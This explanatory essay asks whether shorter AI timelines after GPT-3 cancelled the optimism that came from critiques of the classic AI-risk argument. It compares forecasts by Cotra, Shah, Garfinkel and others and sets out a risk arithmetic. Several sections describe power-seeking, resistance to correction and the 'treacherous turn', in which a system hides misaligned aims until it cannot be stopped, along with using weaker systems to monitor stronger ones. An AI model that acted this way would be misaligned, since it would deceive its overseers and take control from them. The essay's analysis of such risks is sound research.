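# Did shorter AI timelines after GPT-3 cancel the optimism that came from critiques of the AI risk argument?

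## What were the critiques of the AI risk argument, and how far did they lower estimates?

AI safety researchers study whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. Two developments influenced opinion in this field between 2018 and 2022. Several researchers criticised premises of the standard argument for catastrophe and gave fairly low probabilities of one. From 2020, OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 and later results led many of the same people to expect advanced AI sooner. The question is whether these shorter timelines raised their risk estimates enough to cancel the optimism from the critiques.

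A person's *timelines* are their beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, given as a median year or as probabilities by particular years. The *arrival probability*, F(T), is the probability that somebody builds advanced AI by year T. The *conditional risk*, c, is the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds it, written c(t) when it depends on the arrival date t. A *catastrophe estimate* is a stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Two estimates are comparable only if they are for the same event and deadline. If c is the same for every arrival date and catastrophe follows soon after arrival, the estimate for year T is F(T) × c. Shorter timelines raise F(T). A *premise-level critique*, which is an objection to one step of the argument for catastrophe rather than to its conclusion, lowers c.

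Most readers learned the classic argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) or, before that, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, outlined the scenario these writings share. In this scenario, a single AI system makes a massive jump in capability and soon surpasses every other system and every human. Its designers give it a goal, but human preferences are nuanced and hard to write down, so the goal leaves something out. The system is strongly *goal-directed*, meaning that it chooses its actions to bring about an outcome rather than just performing the task in front of it. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so it acquires power and resists correction. In the stock example, a factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible, and the system turns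 the world's resources into paperclips.

### Gradual takeoff

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a gradual one lasts years and lets people see the intermediate systems at work. Definitions vary, however. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom's book counts minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test instead, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. He expected the decisive stretch to take years, so it would count as moderate in Bostrom's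 categories.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues for gradual change from two claims. The first is that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly what people can do) before anybody builds AGI itself, because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make. The second is that this version would transform economic growth and military capability almost as much as AGI would. If both claims hold, AI has large effects earlier, and the first far superhuman system enters a world that weaker systems have already changed. Its owner then has a lead over rivals with nearly comparable machines, but does not leap from ordinary to overwhelming power.

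Defenders of fast takeoff point to human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, yet humans use their intelligence in very different ways, and the change came quickly by evolutionary standards. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains that this suggests to them a "secret sauce" of intelligence, after which progress is very rapid. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so the leap may reflect a change in what evolution selected for. But AI developers push for useful abilities all along, so those abilities should improve step by step.

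Katja Grace of AI Impacts reached much the same position at the same time. But her essay *Will AI see sudden progress?* acknowledges that many people who had considered the question still gave a sudden, local takeoff substantial probability. Christiano himself still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his later debate with Yudkowsky. The critique shifts some probability from a fast takeoff to a gradual one, so anyone who accepts it but thinks a fast takeoff very dangerous will still see considerable risk.

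In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel gave the fullest explanation of why gradual change should make catastrophe less likely. He argued that people who see a change coming can prepare for it. He gave the example of climate change, where awareness has not solved the problem but is still better than waking up one morning to a different climate. Flaws in the design of AI systems should also show up first in weak systems, whose failures would not destroy the world. And if capabilities are spread across many systems, researchers can use some of them to examine or constrain others.

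The natural objection is that a system whose aims differ from its designers' has a reason to hide the difference until nobody can stop it, which is known as a treacherous turn. Garfinkel replied that deception, too, should appear early and in clumsy forms. He cited a robotic gripper that learned to look as if it were holding an object when it was not, and children, who lie often even though adults often catch them. With millions of systems in use, people would notice even a kind of deception that succeeds nine times out of ten. He conceded to Lempel and colleagues that these arguments weaken as progress becomes more discontinuous, because there are fewer earlier systems and less time to learn from them.

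The reply shows that warnings are likely, but not that people will act on them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* uses a few historical cases to make the opposite guess, that a danger with a clear threshold, such as the first nuclear explosion, attracts scrutiny before anyone crosses it, whereas researchers are tempted to take each small step without careful evaluation when capabilities grow slowly. The essay admits that its examples are very limited, but so are the examples on the other side. The word "gradual" is also ambiguous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but fast. Correction needs time as well as continuity, and a smooth takeoff that lasted only a few months would leave little time.

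### Goal-directedness

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, questioned a different step: the claim that any sufficiently capable system must pursue goals. Some people thought this followed from mathematics. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pays a penny for each trade it likes. A trader can collect three pennies from it in three trades and leave it with the fruit it started with. Coherence arguments generalise this to any agent that violates certain axioms of rational choice. Some other strategy would never do worse than the agent's own and would do better in at least one situation. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent that obeys the axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. These people reasoned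 that capable systems will not waste resources, so they will maximise expected utility and therefore have goals and seek power.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, published in 2018, denied that the last inference holds. The theorem places no limit on what the utility function may value. It may value whole histories of the world and not just final states. Take any behaviour at all and define a utility function as follows:

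- u(h) = 1 for every history h in which the system acts exactly as it does act;
- u(h) = 0 for every other history.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore states that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. The reply to Shah that AI Impacts published gives the example of a twitching agent, which may seem to be wasting its resources but has lost nothing if it cares about exactly this sequence of movements.

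Critics accepted the logic of Shah's argument but disputed its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, holds that coherence still creates pressure towards such behaviour even though it does not logically require it. Shah's claim was also narrower than many readers supposed. Commenting on a post by Asya Bergal of AI Impacts, he wrote that he expected powerful AI systems to be "agent-ish", and that he had been arguing against the idea that mathematics requires them to maximise expected utility. His argument removes that proof, but other reasons to expect goal-directed systems remain, above all that people may build or train them that way. Readers who already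 relied on those reasons have no cause to lower their estimates.

Garfinkel criticised the same part of the classic argument by looking at how engineers build AI systems. In the paperclip story, the designers have a capable system first and then give it a goal. Garfinkel pointed out in the 2018 talk that machine learning works roughly the other way round: developers specify a goal or some form of feedback, which then guides the system as it becomes capable. He also doubted that human preferences are too hard to convey to AI systems. Trained systems can recognise faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can write down rules for doing either.

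Garfinkel also told Lempel and colleagues that he objected to how the classic argument predicts power-seeking. According to that argument, most possible goals would lead a very capable agent to seek power, so the systems people build will probably seek it. Garfinkel noted that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one arrangement has them all closed, yet aeroplanes fly with closed windows because engineers don't pick designs at random. Whether AI systems will seek power likewise depends on whether the process that produces them favours benign ones, which counting possible goals cannot settle. The aeroplane analogy cannot settle it either, because engineers know what a closed window looks like, while a developer may not know what a safe goal looks like inside a trained network.

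### What Shah and Garfinkel estimated

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) records an interview from 6 August 2019, ten months before GPT-3 appeared. Shah put the chance that things go well by default at "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe". The summary defines this outcome narrowly, to mean that advanced AI systems do not cause human extinction by adversarially optimising against humans, even without additional intervention from current longtermists (people who prioritise effects on the far future). Shah used the term adversarial optimisation for cases where a system tries to accomplish one thing, humans want another, and the two come into conflict. The figure therefore excludes dangers such as deliberate misuse and a slow handover of the economy to machines. It also sets aside other researchers' opinions. Because the estimate has no deadline, the earlier arrival of advanced AI would raise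 the implied risk only if it also made AI more dangerous.

He gave the most weight to gradual takeoff. He expected systems to fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones. The large body of work on fairness in machine learning suggested to him that researchers would fix the underlying fault, though he recognised that others expect developers to patch the surface problem and redeploy. He also thought institutions would be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everybody else. His second reason was interpretability. He thought more powerful systems would probably use concepts that humans also use, such as objects, causes and deception, and so become easier to understand.

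The last critique concerned goal-directedness. Shah doubted that future systems would divide neatly into an objective and an intelligence that serves it. He described networks trained by reward as carrying out a collection of heuristics that happened to correlate with reward. But he told AI Impacts that this mostly "reduces my confidence in existing arguments" and is not an argument for safety. He thought it about 70% likely that AGI, if it came from current techniques within two decades, would be a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve something. By his own account, then, most of his optimism came from the takeoff critique.

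He gave about a 50% chance of AGI within two decades, though he was very uncertain, so his optimism in 2019 did not depend on the danger being far off.

Garfinkel's 2018 talk gave no probability, and he said that none of his concerns were meant to be decisive. In the later interview he compared himself to someone who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof has not established it. Asked how much less weight he now gave the AI risk argument than a year and a half before, he told Lempel and colleagues that his estimate of the likelihood of existential safety failures had fallen by maybe "roughly an order of magnitude". He was still concerned, more generally, because AI systems have known safety problems and the danger may grow with their power.

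The interview appeared in July 2020, about a year after it was recorded. Shortly afterwards, Garfinkel took readers' questions on an effective altruism forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. One reader asked how likely he thought AI was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. He put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, and said this was low among people who work on long-term AI safety and governance, though not uniquely low.

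### The missing "before" figures

Garfinkel's is the only explicit before-and-after comparison among these cases, but the earlier estimate is a reconstruction. A reader of the AMA inferred that if the drop was tenfold, the original estimate must have been 1% to 10%. Garfinkel replied that the numbers sounded "pretty reasonable", though he also thought the classic arguments might support a much higher figure for someone convinced by them. The comparison is inexact because the tenfold drop concerns only accidents (safety failures), while the range of 0.1% to 1% covers existential catastrophe from AI by any route. In the interview he said that his concern about other routes had risen, though by less than his concern about accidents had fallen, so a drop of somewhat less than tenfold in the overall estimate would fit his statements best.

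There is no earlier estimate from Shah to compare with his 10% risk, and the closest substitute is a conditional one. He told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more, though he endorsed that figure even less than his others. Taken at face value, this means he can have given such a jump a probability of at most about 14%, since 0.14 × 0.7 already accounts for the whole 10%. Someone who shared his 70% but thought the jump as likely as not would estimate the risk at 35% or more. If the case for gradual takeoff then brought that person down to Shah's 10%, their estimate would fall by a factor of at least 3.5. Nobody has reported making exactly this change. Christiano's one-in-three chance of fast takeoff cannot be used in the same calculation, because his economic test counts many takeoffs as fast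 that last far longer than a week.

The stated estimates are imprecise. In the discussion under Bergal's post, Shah said he might have answered 80% or 95% at another time of day or with slightly different wording. Those answers imply risks of 20% and 5%, a fourfold difference without any change in argument or evidence. One commenter objected to the description of his 90% as unusually high, since hardly any safety researchers had published a number to compare it with. Bergal replied that she had based the description on her impression from conversations, largely in the San Francisco Bay Area.

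People also disagreed about whether many individuals had revised their views. Garfinkel was confident that average views in the effective altruism community had become less gloomy over the three years to 2020, and he named Christiano's essay as an influence. A colleague disagreed in the same thread. He said that most people he could think of who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one, and that the average had moved because younger researchers, whose outlook was closer to Christiano's, had joined. Shah agreed with Garfinkel. If the colleague was right, much of the apparent reduction came from a change in who was giving estimates, and fewer people had lowered estimates that shorter timelines could raise again.

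Garfinkel said the shift included a loss of confidence in very short timelines as well as in sudden progress, though he remarked that little new evidence for long timelines had emerged. Some of the optimism of 2020 may therefore have come from later expected dates rather than from the critiques, and a return to shorter timelines would reverse that part of the optimism.

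## How much did timelines shorten between 2020 and 2022?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, documented the return to shorter timelines in the most detail. Her 2020 report gave a median date of roughly 2050 for *transformative AI*, her term for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In August 2022 she moved that date to roughly 2040, but said that new results from AI laboratories were not the main reason.

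### From GPT-3 to the MATH benchmark

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published *scaling laws* for language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. The models' prediction error fell smoothly as the researchers increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the computation used in training. GPT-3, released in the middle of the year, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could translate a sentence or answer a question after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for those tasks. These results suggested that developers could get more capable systems by spending more on computation, without a new theory of intelligence.

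The results of 2022 strengthened this impression. In March, DeepMind's Chinchilla beat a model four times its size that had taken about as much computation to train, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on far more text. Developers had evidently been building models too large for their data. In April, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, showed marked gains on problems that need several steps of reasoning. The clearest surprise was on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for secondary-school students. Forecasters in a 2021 contest had expected the best system of mid-2022 to solve about 13% of them. Google's Minerva, which was PaLM with further training on mathematical text, solved about 50%.

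### Cotra's two forecasts

Cotra's 2020 report used several biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. It then used trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford it. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI more precisely as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. In 2022 she published new probabilities.

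| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% probability by | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% probability by | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% probability by | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% probability by | about 2064 | about 2050 |
| Arrival probability for 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Arrival probability for 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The early dates in the forecast became about six years earlier and the late dates about 14 years earlier, but the probabilities rose most for near deadlines. F(2036) more than doubled, while F(2050) rose by only a fifth, so any effect on a catastrophe estimate depends heavily on its deadline.

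The numbers are rough. Commenters pointed out that the 2022 figures imply a 5% chance of arrival between 2026 and 2030 and then 20% over the following six years. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. Others objected that the annual probability falls from almost 4% just before 2040 to 1% just after. She answered that spending on training was growing too fast to last, and that once that growth slowed, each additional year would add less probability.

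The 2020 figures also don't describe what Cotra believed before GPT-3. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, a month after GPT-3's release, and published the report that September. Her model already gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work, given a large but not astronomical amount of computation. The ten-year shift therefore leaves out any effect GPT-3 had already had on her views.

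### New evidence, rethinking and a lower bar

Cotra gave seven reasons for her shorter timelines, roughly in order of importance.

| Reason | Kind |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough to transform the world | Lower bar |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Rethinking |
| A language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain might be enough | Rethinking |
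| Investment and AI tools will speed up research beyond past trends | Rethinking |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | New evidence |
| Some benchmarks fell faster than forecasters had predicted | New evidence |
| Computation was already cheaper in 2020 than she had assumed | Correction |

Only two of Cotra's seven reasons are new evidence about AI progress, and she lists them fifth and sixth. She had already assumed that deep learning would continue to scale, so two years without hitting a limit made her only modestly more confident. She thought the benchmark results should shorten her timelines somewhat, but she was unsure how much and had not followed individual capabilities closely.

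The first reason is that she came to think a less general model would be enough. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research and engineering would suffice, because it would soon help to build the more general one. In her simplified example, a field needs ten years to produce an AI scientist. If AI systems that do the development work make the field ten times faster, the wait falls to one year.

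Part of the shift in her median thus comes from choosing an easier milestone. She also reasons that the upheaval itself would come sooner, so the shift is more than a change of label. But anyone who doubts the feedback loop should accept less of the shift. One commenter doubted it, arguing that progress is limited by computation as well as researchers' labour. He noted that the record scores on MATH and on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, came from mostly familiar techniques combined with massive computation.

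Much of Cotra's rethinking follows from the lower bar. In 2020 she had expected that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly. Training that ability looked likely to take a lot of compute, because each practice task would take a long time. By 2022 she saw little sign that it would take less, but she now thought that a system for writing machine-learning code could do without the ability. She therefore gave more weight to training methods close to those behind GPT-3.

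Computation per dollar in 2020 was nearly ten times what she had assumed, a gain that would have taken about eight years on her own projection. Correcting this would have moved her median by less than eight years, because spending and algorithms were also improving.

Many people took Chinchilla as a sign of faster progress, but it pushed the dates in Cotra's model slightly later. The model set the size of a transformative network by comparison with the brain, then estimated how much data was needed to train it. In 2020 she had assumed that a network ten times larger needs about six times as much data, whereas Chinchilla found that it needs ten times as much, so training costs more. Some commenters thought the dates should have moved earlier, since a better training method makes any given level of performance cheaper. Which way they move depends on whether one holds the network's size or its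 performance fixed. Cotra was also surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models, but she judged her reasons for longer timelines much weaker than her seven reasons for shorter ones.

She also suspected that social pressure was affecting her numbers. A big revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise slowly. But most people around her already felt that AI was coming soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short.

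### Lifland, Barnett and Metaculus

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranked first on the forecasting platform INFER, responded more directly to new results. He had previously given transformative AI a little over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In a mid-2022 review of his forecasting record, he gave about 20% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, which had been Cotra's median two years earlier. He and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and he moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He attributed his shorter timelines partly to MATH, but also to rethinking his scepticism and to the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected advanced AI much sooner. Lifland had no clear model of which abilities were still missing, and he called his way of turning benchmark results into dates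 "very brittle".

Matthew Barnett offered bets against short timelines in the spring of 2022. By December he had changed his mind "substantially", and *Updating my AI timelines* gives his new median as 2047 and the most likely date as 2035. He defined the event as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, or something comparable. This is close to Cotra's definition of an economy that doubles every two and a half years, which means growth of about 32% a year. Barnett's median allows for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that his overall view is wrong. Without those allowances, he leaned towards a date before 2039. Cotra's 2020 model also left out events that might halt AI research, so 2039 is probably the fairer figure to compare with her 2040.

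Barnett did not state his earlier median, so the size of his change is unknown. Like Cotra, he had a mixture of reasons. ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could sustain long chains of reasoning, but he attributed this change of mind to his own earlier ignorance rather than to new abilities, since he had tried GPT-3 but had never been good at finding the right prompts. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of 20. The last reason in *Updating my AI timelines* is that almost everyone else was moving towards shorter timelines, which he thought deserved weight even after adjusting for bandwagon effects.

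The three revisions are not independent, because Lifland's original forecast started from Cotra's report and both drew on Kokotajlo. If Barnett was partly following other forecasters, his revision adds less to the case for short timelines than an independent one would.

Numbers were scarce outside this small circle. Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, described a shift among what appeared to be several hundred people in effective altruism. He had read the opinions of dozens of them and found that they almost never gave a figure. An answer to his question listed the medians of April 2022 on Metaculus, a site that combines the forecasts of its users:

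- 2045 for a general AI, with the middle half of the distribution running from 2032 to 2067;
- 2032 for a "weakly general" AI, with the middle half running from 2026 to 2044.

According to the same answer, recent AI news had brought new forecasters to Metaculus, and a system could meet the site's criteria without being able to replace people at every task. The Metaculus medians, like the optimism of 2020, may therefore partly reflect who had recently joined.

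The thread Gaensbauer started also quotes Christiano, who put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%. He said that AI success at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 might raise it to 40% "or something like that". A few months after Christiano's estimate, Cotra gave 50% for the same date.

### People who did not move

Barnett noticed two exceptions to the general shift: people who already expected advanced AI within five to 15 years, and a few others such as the economist Robin Hanson. One commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* roughly fit the first group. His median was already between 2032 and 2042, and he didn't change it after ChatGPT, although he became more worried about the risk. Another commenter, whose timelines were much longer than the forum's average, didn't change his either, pointing out that 2022 was almost over and he still couldn't get a GPT system to order him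 a USB stick online.

Among the critics, Shah was closer to the first group. His 2019 forecast for AGI implies a median near 2039, close to the date Cotra reached three years later for transformative AI, a slightly different milestone. Someone who already expected AGI that soon had less room to shorten their timelines, and so less optimism to lose by doing so.

### The 2020 forecast in hindsight

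Since 2022, even Cotra's revised dates have come to look late to many forecasters. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment, her method held up well but one input was badly wrong. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected *effective computation*, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

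Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year when Cotra had expected 30%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and assumed slower progress than it reported. She also acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other. None of the seven reasons she gave in 2022 for shortening her timelines directly corrected the rate, though a reader asked at the time whether it was too low. Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030 for AGI when it uses measured growth rates instead of the assumed ones. Nobody can yet check that date, so *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* can only compare it with what other forecasters now expect.

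Lifland's timelines have changed much more since 2022 than they did that year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts his median for an automated coder, an easier milestone than transformative AI, at mid-2030. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts that the group shortened its timelines again that November. A catastrophe estimate from 2026 therefore reflects a much larger change in timelines than the one between 2020 and 2022, so we can't use it to measure the effect of the earlier change.

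Cotra has also found her more recent forecasts too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

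Cotra's newest statement, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), responds to a finding by METR, the research organisation where she now works. METR found that AI capabilities at the developer Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. It attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI's automation of research, the feedback loop that Cotra had put first among her reasons in 2022. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation is not a statement of her median forecast.

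The evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Cotra also called for much more concrete evidence.

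## By how much can an earlier arrival date raise a catastrophe estimate?

Shorter timelines can raise a catastrophe estimate in two ways. If the estimate has a deadline, an earlier forecast makes advanced AI more likely to arrive before it. This effect is simple arithmetic and has a strict upper limit. AI that comes sooner may also be more dangerous, if the risk once advanced AI arrives depends on when it arrives. That second effect depends on judgements about safety research, hardware and competition, and people disagree even about whether earlier arrival raises or lowers the risk.

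### The deadline channel

If the conditional risk is constant, then

P(catastrophe by T) = F(T) × c.

If someone's probability that AI arrives by year T rises from F(T) to F′(T) while c stays the same, their catastrophe estimate rises by a factor of F′(T)/F(T). Since F′(T) cannot exceed 1, this factor cannot exceed 1/F(T). Someone who gave a 50% chance of arrival by year T can at most double their estimate, even if they become certain of it. Someone who gave 80% can raise their estimate by at most a quarter.

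Cotra's revision raised F(2036) from 15% to 35%, a factor of 2.3, but raised F(2050) only from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2. Suppose someone with her timelines also accepted a critique that halved c, say from 20% to 10%.

| Deadline | Before either change | After the critique alone | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 3% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 2050 | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| None (AI certain to arrive eventually) | 20% | 10% | 10% |

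This person's shorter timelines more than cancel the critique's effect on their 2036 estimate, which ends up slightly higher, but reverse only a fifth of its effect on their 2050 estimate, which ends up much lower. Shorter timelines don't raise an estimate that has no deadline, such as Shah's 2019 figure, or one that is conditional on somebody building advanced AI. Garfinkel's range of 0.1% to 1% covered the next century. He did not state an arrival probability, but if he thought advanced AI was 80% likely to arrive in that time, shorter timelines could have raised the top of his range only to 1.25%.

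The *offset share* extends the comparison to critiques of other sizes. Because shorter timelines and critiques both multiply the estimate, the share is defined with logarithms. It is the rise in the log of the estimate due to shorter timelines, divided by the fall due to the critique. A share of 1 means full cancellation. For the 2036 deadline and a critique that halves c, the share is ln 2.33 / ln 2, or 1.22. The table below uses Cotra's change in timelines throughout. It includes a 3.5-fold reduction, the smallest that the case for gradual takeoff could produce in the earlier example based on Shah's figures, and the tenfold reduction that Garfinkel reported for safety failures.

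| Critique divides c by | Offset share, 2036 | Offset share, 2050 | Offset share, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0 |

An earlier arrival date can fully cancel the optimism from a critique only if the critique is mild and the deadline is near. Even then, the absolute change is small, because the arrival probability rises by a large factor only where it started low. With c at 10%, Cotra's revision adds two percentage points to the catastrophe estimate for 2036 and one point for 2050.

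If catastrophe comes ten years after AI arrives, a catastrophe by 2050 requires arrival by 2040. In 2022, Cotra put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 50%. Linear interpolation between her 2020 figures for 2036 and 2050 gives about 25%. The factor for the 2050 deadline would then be about 2 instead of 1.2. For the same deadline, people who expect a slow loss of control should therefore react more strongly to shorter timelines than people who expect a sudden one.

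F and c should also refer to the same kind of AI. Cotra's 2022 forecast is for a less general system than her 2020 forecast. The less general system arrives earlier, which raises F(T), but it may also be less dangerous, so combining the new F with a c estimated for the more capable system may overstate the risk. Some of the rise is still real if the less general system soon helps to build the more capable one, as Cotra expected.

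### Reasons for conditional risk to change with the date

If the risk depends on the arrival date, the estimate becomes a weighted sum:

P(catastrophe) = Σ f(t) × c(t),

where f(t) is the probability that advanced AI arrives in period t. For an estimate with a deadline, the sum includes only periods before the deadline. Shorter timelines move probability from later periods to earlier ones, so they raise an estimate without a deadline only if c(t) is higher for the earlier periods.

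The most familiar reason to expect earlier arrival to raise the risk of catastrophe is that it leaves less time for safety research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on choosing priorities under different timelines, adds that the safety field is growing and would grow further if AI arrived later. It puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If safety research grew at that rate, the field would be 11–39% as large when AI arrived as it would be ten years later. Governments would also have had less time to act. In Forethought's scenario for fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, there are no binding international agreements on transformative AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

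Other considerations favour early arrival. One is a *hardware overhang*, a stock of cheap and powerful computers that could run advanced AI as soon as somebody worked out how to build it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that an overhang would let more organisations build superintelligence, and in the worst case anyone could do it on a personal computer. Competition would probably be worse, small laboratories might not be able to afford safety teams, and inspectors would find it harder to monitor them all. If AI arrives while the necessary hardware is still expensive, only a few large and visible developers can build it.

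This argument doesn't show that developers should hurry. Large laboratories could prevent an overhang by buying as much hardware as possible, but McAleese notes that this might speed up AI and leave less time for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). He thought the net effect could easily be harmful and suggested slowing hardware progress instead. The argument is also weaker when developers already train with as much computation as they can afford, because little unused capacity then builds up.

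*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that if timelines are short, today's top companies, mostly in the West, are more likely to still be in the lead. These companies may find it easier to coordinate on safety than the companies and states that would otherwise replace them. But the argument holds only if they cooperate in practice, and even a small group can race instead.

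The sharpest disagreement is about how timelines affect takeoff speed. The same essay holds that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. It grants that a late takeoff would look safer if it were equally continuous, but considers that less likely. Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AI arrives later. One reason is that better software, better chip designs and more chip factories could each speed up AI progress in a feedback loop, and the faster loops are likely to be automated first. Another is that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive later and then advance more slowly. Forethought thinks fast takeoff raises the risk of AI taking over, because developers plan to use weaker, trusted systems to monitor and train stronger ones, and this works less well when capabilities rise quickly.

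The difficulty of improving AI links late arrival with slow takeoff, which affects how to interpret c(t), but this link does not imply that *delaying* AI would slow its takeoff. If a government held back AI that was easy to build, AI might arrive late and still take off fast. A person who learns that AI will come early learns something about how hard it is to build, and can reasonably raise their estimate for that reason, even if they think a deliberate delay would achieve nothing. To explain a change of estimate, we need to know the risk a person expects given each arrival date, whereas to decide about a delay, we need to know the effect of changing the date. Much of the argument about hardware overhangs concerns the effect of a delay.

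Forethought's main reason for thinking that an earlier arrival could lower the risk is that current methods may be unusually safe. Today's systems learn first from human text, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would lack that understanding. If superintelligence comes soon, it is more likely to come from current methods. Forethought still considers it "quite likely" that the overall risk of AI takeover is lower on longer timelines.

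### McAleese's linear model

Few people had estimated c(t) by 2022. McAleese observed that researchers had worked hard on predicting the arrival date but apparently much less on how that date affects the risk. He began his own model, the final project for an AI safety course, with the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022. He reasoned that this risk would be perhaps 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. He took his lower limit from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the 21st century, which already assumes a large effort to reduce the danger. He chose 50% because people had done some alignment work by 2022, but not much.

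He then guessed that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. This gives

c(t) = 50% − 1% × (t − 2022),

which reaches zero after 50 years. Cotra's change of median from 2050 to 2040 would move c from 22% to 32%, a factor of 1.45. This change would apply even to an estimate without a deadline, which the deadline channel leaves untouched. By itself it would make up for slightly more than half of a critique that halved the risk, with an offset share of 0.54.

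This result depends on assumptions that McAleese made for a different purpose. He wanted to compare AI with other dangers, some thousands of times smaller, so he accepted estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. The comparison with the critiques needs much more precision. If a year of research removed 0.3 percentage points of risk instead of one, moving arrival from 2050 to 2040 would add only three points. If it removed three points, the risk would fall to zero before 2040 and the earlier date would add nothing. His two estimates of the rate, one point a year and 50 years to solve the problem, aren't independent evidence, because each follows from the other once the starting risk is 50%.

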